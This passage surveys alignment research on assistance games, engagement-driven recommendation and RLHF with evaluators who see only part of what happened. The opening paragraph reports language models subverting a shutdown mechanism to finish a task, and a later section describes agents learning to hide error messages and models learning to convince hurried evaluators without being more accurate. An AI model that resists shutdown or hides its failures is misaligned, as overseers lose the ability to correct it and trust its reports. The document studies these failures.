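Benavoli and colleagues would also exempt some orders from this weighing. They propose that an instruction to shut down should take priority over the task, however valuable it is. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Giving shutdown priority gives up whatever a helper could gain by ignoring a mistaken shutdown, but it also protects people when the helper's model of them is wrong.

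### An assistant that infers what someone is building

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10^400. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each action that brings the house closer to the plan earns one point, and each action that takes it further away loses one.

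A widely used reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from acting. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search ahead for good actions.

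The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several ways of modelling these people. The table shows three of these models working without an assistant. A lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
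| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model was the worst at predicting actions and built much faster than people did. The imitator predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their assistant with the combined model.

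The simulated person took 245 actions to build the house alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 26% of the house. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

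The results show that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour. But the participants had the plan on their screens, so they knew exactly what to build, and a misplaced block was clearly an error. The study didn't test whether an assistant can help someone who is confused about her own goal, or whose mistakes look like preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge noticed. Someone would still have to write down the tasks, so this method also starts from known goals.

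### Clicks and values

Social media companies help people choose what to read and watch, usually without asking them what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make its users happy but judges its success by how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping to stop.

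In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item is worth v to her reflective side until she has had enough, and W is what her time would be worth elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks her impulsive side, and then she looks at the next one whether she wants to or not. On an average visit,

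items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time before she has had enough, and the second covers the time after that, when she is only losing time. For example, if v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
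| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 91% (10 in 11) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | She stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximises viewing will raise p until her visits are worth nothing to her. If it raises p any further, she quits abruptly. The platform could also have reached 20 items by raising q to 0.95 and leaving p at zero, and her visit would then be worth 20. The length of a visit can't distinguish these cases. Her decision whether to visit is more informative, because in this model only her reflective side makes it.

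Content that is hard to put down isn't always bad for her. Suppose it is also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The best p for her is then about 0.68, where a visit is worth 14.7 instead of 10. A platform that removed everything with impulsive appeal would leave her worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a user's reflective side as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption, though many people who regret an evening of scrolling would probably accept it.

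*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

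People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's selection contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement therefore seems to be a weak guide to what people say they want, and a misleading one for political tweets.

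Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards the other side almost unchanged. A pool of only 20 tweets may have contained few civil ones from the other side. The study also measured only immediate reactions, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

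Platforms rarely have answers like these for every item. Milli's thesis describes a method that treats clicking "don't show me this", a rare and deliberate action, as strong evidence that a person doesn't value an item. The method uses these clicks to learn how likes, replies and other common actions relate to what people value. It was tried on data from millions of Twitter users.

The thesis also studies people who know they face temptation. Someone who blocks a video site after ten in the evening is choosing which options she will have later. Milli proves that choices between such sets of options, called menus, can reveal what a person wants on reflection, and that an analyst who ignores temptation and treats her as rational can't recover this preference. For n items, the method needs on the order of n² log n comparisons, or n log n for an approximate answer. It assumes that the person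 predicts her own lapses correctly, so it would not work for the naive walker who stopped for a doughnut.

### Feedback from people who misjudge what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit scores to people's comparisons of outputs and train an AI system to produce outputs that score well. The people making the comparisons may overlook a visible error, or they may be unable to see what the system did.

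*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what happened. They form a belief about the rest and make noisily rational choices given that belief. Standard training then rewards the system for the value the evaluators think it produced.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the evaluator, who reads only the log. To see what training would favour, suppose for illustration that an installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 10, an open failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. When the log contains no message, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it didn't try, so she values the log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

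| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 2 | 4.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on her feedback teaches the agent to hide its errors. The open attempt would look better to her only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but an evaluator who sees no message suspects that the agent did nothing. Training can then favour a long log that she would prefer not to read, because it proves that the agent did the work.

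Lang and colleagues call the first pattern *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better by making evaluators overrate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the system makes evaluators underrate it less but gets a worse result. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these patterns. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

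Developers could try to model what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even with an exact model of those beliefs, feedback can be too limited to identify the evaluator's values fully. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, feedback reveals only an average value for the two cases.

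Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 studies of language models by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues as detailed evidence that training produces deceptive behaviour when evaluators have limited information or time. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made language models better at convincing hurried evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. More feedback from the same evaluators would strengthen this tendency. Lang and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as fully inspecting some outputs or finding reliable ways to question the system about what it did.

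### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods aim to satisfy a person's preferences once the helper has inferred them correctly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against this aim.

A ranking of options doesn't capture the meaning of the values behind it. Someone who calls a joke cruel gives a reason for disliking it, but ranking that joke below another doesn't record the reason. Some values may also resist comparison on a single scale. A woman deciding between her career and caring for her father may have no exchange rate between the two, although a utility function requires one.

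They also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that even if it had to, expected utility theory wouldn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A bully, for example, can have perfectly consistent preferences. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected by the systems has agreed to.

Such a standard might require a shopping assistant to tell customers the failure rate and to get permission before canceling a purchase. The assistant could then act well without estimating that there was a 60% chance the shopper had made a mistake. A standard can also protect people other than the user. An assistant devoted to one person's preferences would protect others only as far as that person cared about them.

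One response is to keep preferences as the target but drop the assumptions that cause trouble. Benavoli and colleagues do this by letting people leave options unranked and by giving some instructions absolute priority. This handles values that can't be traded off against each other, but it doesn't help decide which preferences a helper should refuse to serve.

A defender of assistance games could also reply that θ could include the standards of a role as well as tastes, since Laidlaw and colleagues let it stand for any information that describes the shared goal. But the person in an assistance game already knows θ, whereas people negotiating a standard may still be working out what they want from it.

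Replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the need for inference either. An assistant that follows every rule for waiters still has to find out whether a customer wants cake or salad. The people who negotiate the standards can also have mistaken beliefs or competing interests. Shoppers who think 15% of devices fail may see no need for a rule about disclosing the failure rate, and retailers who profit from that belief have little reason to propose one.
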